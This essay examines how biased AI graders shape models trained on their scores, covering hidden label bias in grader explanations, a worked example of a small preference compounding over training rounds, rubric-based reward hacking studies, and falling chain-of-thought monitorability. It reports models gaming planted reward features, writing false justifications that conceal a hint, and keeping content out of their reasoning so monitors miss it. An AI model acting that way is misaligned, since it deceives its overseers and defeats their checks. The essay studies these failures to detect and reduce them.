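A grader's explanations often omit what influenced its verdict, so reading them for signs of bias can miss it, though this would be much less work than running a test. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose the better of two responses and give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each response, they added an invented label, such as a note that an expert had written it, or that it dated from 1950 or 2025. Then they swapped the labels and asked again.

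On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other was labelled 1950. With the labels reversed, it chose the same responses 42% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 58% to 42%. The explanations cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and none of them, from either model under any label, mentioned the labels.

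A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), found much the same with six graders and more kinds of label, including the supposed author's age, gender and education. There were exceptions on the everyday questions, where Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%, yet swapping the dates still moved their choices by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, the two models mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of explanations.

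An omission does not prove that the rest of the explanation is false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced it. For example, a 2025 label might lead a grader to look harder for clarity in a response and find some. Detecting omissions automatically is also unreliable. In the same paper, researchers checked a model that decided whether a response credited a hint, and only 36% of the cases it flagged were correct.

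*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes changing a feature that should not matter and checking whether the grader's verdict and explanation stay the same. This test doesn't depend on the grader's own account of its judgment. The agreement gap applies the same idea to the grader's own answer, which should not matter when two responses are equally sound.

A grader can be biased even if all its objections are true, because it may scrutinise some responses more closely than others. Reading its explanations one by one would not reveal this, because they omit the objections it could have raised against responses like C but didn't.

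## Using the grades to train a model

A grader's preference for its own answer does more damage when a developer trains a model on the grades. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a task, the grader scores them, and an update makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of updates, whatever the grader consistently scores higher becomes more common, whether or not it is better.

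### A small preference, repeated

Take the biased grader from the agreement-gap test, which passes 92% of sound responses that answer 9 to the staff-table question and 74% of equally sound ones that answer 14. Suppose that a model starts by giving each answer half the time, always with sound reasons. In each round, the developer keeps the responses that pass and retrains the model to give the two answers in the same proportions. If *p* is the share that answers 9, the share after one round is

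0.92*p* / (0.92*p* + 0.74(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.5, this gives 55.4%. Each further round multiplies the odds of answering 9 by the same factor, 0.92/0.74, or about 1.24. The last column of the table is for a milder grader that passes 92% of the 9s and 87% of the 14s.

| Round | Share answering 9 | Pass rate | Share answering 9, milder grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 55.4% | 84.0% | 51.4% |
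| 5 | 74.8% | 87.5% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 89.8% | 90.2% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 91.8% | 75.4% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92.0% | 94.2% |

The calendar-year answer nearly disappears, although it was never wrong. The pass rate rises by 9 points, which would look like progress on a training chart, but every response was sound at the start and none has improved. The milder grader's 5-point gap has much the same effect more slowly, and a test with 100 responses in each group would probably not detect the gap. A strict grader that passes both answers 74% of the time does not change the mix of answers.

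In practice, the usual training method, GRPO, scores each response relative to the others written for the same task, and developers often limit how far the model can drift from its starting point. A grader's preference also can't shift the model from one answer to another unless the model sometimes produces both, so a model that always answers 14 would get lower grades without being pushed towards 9.

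The damage is worse if the grader only compares answers with its own answer, 9. It passes response C, which contradicts itself, and rejects response A, which is sound, so training would favour the bad reasoning.

### What happens with a planted preference

The experiments closest to this example used a planted preference for a surface feature instead of an answer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had one model score responses against a rubric and another add a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature: particular words, a fixed format, a blessing, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, with one feature per run.

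In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the feature, and its reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus instead lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. The researchers suspect that in the other two runs the model rarely produced the feature in the first place.

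The model picked up some features by step 68 and others only after step 450. It picked up features sooner if they already tended to appear in good responses. The grader's preferred answer may therefore spread fastest where the model's better responses already tend to reach it, which is also where an evaluator would have the most trouble telling the grader's preference from real improvement.

### Rewarding outcomes, steps or criteria

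The simplest reward depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference. If the reference is 9, every calendar-year answer gets no reward. A matching answer gets full reward even when the reasoning is bad, so training could reinforce flawed solutions like those Wu and colleagues found. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed a planted hint. The models often invented false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

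Rewarding individual steps is an older approach to this problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI, 2023) used human labels for individual steps of mathematical solutions. A model trained on these labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers. The researchers only used the model to choose among finished solutions, so the result is weak evidence of what a solver would learn from training on its scores. In principle, a step grader can treat 9 and 14 alike by judging each count against the stated reading. This advantage shrinks when developers label a step by how often a solver reaches the reference answer from that step.

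Since 2025, many developers have used rubrics as rewards for tasks without a checkable answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then checked the criteria that the training grader had newly credited.

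With the weak grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. About a third of the wrong credits came from treating something unstated as if the response had said it. Graders make the same mistake when they pass solutions with a missing step.

Using a stronger grader did not fix the problems with the rubric. On medical questions, the three models preferred the response from the model trained with the stronger grader on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something. The preference without the rubric may partly reflect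 a taste for shorter responses, but the fall in accuracy (0.85 points on a seven-point scale) is harder to dismiss. The researchers ran each setup only once. A criterion that assumes one answer works like the planted bonus, because every response that reaches that answer gets the extra credit.

The small proof-writing model from *QED-Nano* had better results. For each problem, Qu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a 7-point marking scheme and GPT-OSS-20B grade 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 33.3% to 44.9% on one proof benchmark, but the score barely changed on another (39.5% to 40.0%). The score on short-answer problems also rose, from 57.5% to 67.5%, although the training included no such problems. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the proofs, mostly agreed with the automatic grades, and found no clear sign that the model was gaming the grader.

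That check could find bad proofs with high grades, but not sound approaches that the model had stopped using. This matters because the training prompt told the grader to penalise omitted rubric steps, even in proofs that did not need them. The evaluator noticed that the model had a strong tendency to use heavy computation in geometry. Qu and colleagues think this reflects the reasoning that current training rewards, but nobody tested whether the marking schemes contributed.

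### Strict and lenient graders

A grader's severity can also affect what a system learns from it. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Swiss law exams. Over six rounds, each model rewrote its own instructions in response to a grader's feedback, while its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then scored the resulting answers with that grader and with another. DeepSeek-V3 was the strict grader and Qwen3-32B the lenient one. The table shows the gain over the original instructions, in points out of 100.

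| Model answering | Strict grader's score, tuned on strict | Strict grader's score, tuned on lenient | Lenient grader's score, tuned on lenient | Lenient grader's score, tuned on strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

Nagl, a co-author of the study, summarises the result as overfitting to the strict grader's disposition. In three of the four rows, instructions tuned on the lenient grader did better with the strict grader than those tuned on the strict grader, though the difference is small for Qwen3-32B.

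The instructions suggest why. The strict grader's feedback was mostly about what to leave out, and it led to many narrow rules, such as which articles of the Swiss criminal code to avoid in a defamation case. The lenient grader's feedback was about omissions and led to general advice, such as setting out the arguments on both sides.

Severity may not be the cause, since there was only one grader of each kind and the two models differ in many other ways. No person checked whether the answers improved, either. But the result is a reason to doubt the common advice that a harsher grader makes a safer reward, because a grader that penalizes everything it would not have written trains the model to copy its habits.

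### Training against written principles

Questions about values often have no reference answer, so developers have graders check responses against written principles. Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), which used a fixed set of general principles for every task. In that method, a model picks whichever of two responses better follows a principle. Nobody lists the acceptable conclusions, so the grader's own view can decide the choice when the principle doesn't.

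OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) used more specific text, training models to reason about the company's safety policies before answering. During reinforcement learning, the grader saw the relevant policy and the answer but not the reasoning, to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. The policies specify whether to comply, refuse or give a limited answer, which leaves little room for a different defensible conclusion. That suits a rule about dangerous requests, where the developer has decided what should happen.

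In the Himalayan dilemma, a grader that found turning back slightly more caring could, over many updates, teach a model to always turn back. Criteria that credit an argument whichever conclusion it reaches, like most of those in *MoReBench*, would be a better reward there. None of these studies trained a model on such criteria, and Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained on them might learn to list considerations without weighing them.

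### When the reasoning is also evidence

Developers also read the reasoning that models write before an answer to look for signs of misbehaviour. If training rewards reasoning that a grader scores highly, the model learns to write what the grader prefers. That reasoning may then support the answer better but reveal less about how the model reached it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several organisations, calls this opportunity for monitoring promising but fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

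That chance has since shrunk. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

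The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

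Grading the reasoning is only one possible cause of reduced monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining and some changes in model design improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over what it writes. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of tests with medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

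Reading a model's reasoning can even mislead a monitor. Exame reports that in one simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the difference or say how many cases the figures cover, and other tests have found that seeing the reasoning helps monitors. But a grader that drops a correct objection because an explanation is fluent would be a bad source of rewards.

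### Comparing the remedies

Using several graders helps if their preferences differ. In the staff-table example, averaging the biased grader with one that favours 14 equally strongly cancels the bias. If two of three graders favour 9, the average pass rates are 86% for 9 and 80% for 14, and 81% of responses still answer 9 after 20 rounds. Elganayni and colleagues tuned instructions using the lowest score from a panel of three graders each time. The tuned instructions scored 0.99 points higher with one of those graders and 0.78 lower with another.

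A developer who knows the acceptable readings could also score each response only against others that take the same reading. Responses that answer 14 would be compared only with each other, so the grader's preference for one reading would cancel out. None of these studies tested this.

Checks outside the training reward can show when the model has started to cater to the grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses tasks unlike the training ones. Every 20 training steps, it has both the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family score the same responses, and it looks for the point where their scores diverge. A grader that is equally harsh on everything shifts its whole curve without causing a divergence. In the staff-table example, a neutral second grader would keep passing 83% of responses while the first grader's pass rate rose to 92%. But if the second grader also favoured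 9, its pass rate would rise too, and the curves might never diverge.

People therefore need to check some of the output. Part of this check needs no expertise, such as counting how many responses answer 9 and how many answer 14 at the start and end of training. Comparing over time matters because each response may look fine by itself. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compared early and late responses, and it detected the planted preferences in all six affected runs. Monitors that judged each training step separately missed three of the six. The people checking should also give the grader sound responses based on the neglected reading, written by someone else because the model may no longer produce any.

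The third remedy is to grade only the explanation that the user receives, not the working before it. This suits proofs well, and *QED-Nano*'s training examples already separated the reasoning from the proof. The drawback is that mistakes in the working go unpenalised unless they reach the explanation. Training can also still distort the working when it is ungraded. In Anthropic's experiment with hints, the models were rewarded for their answers and still wrote false justifications.
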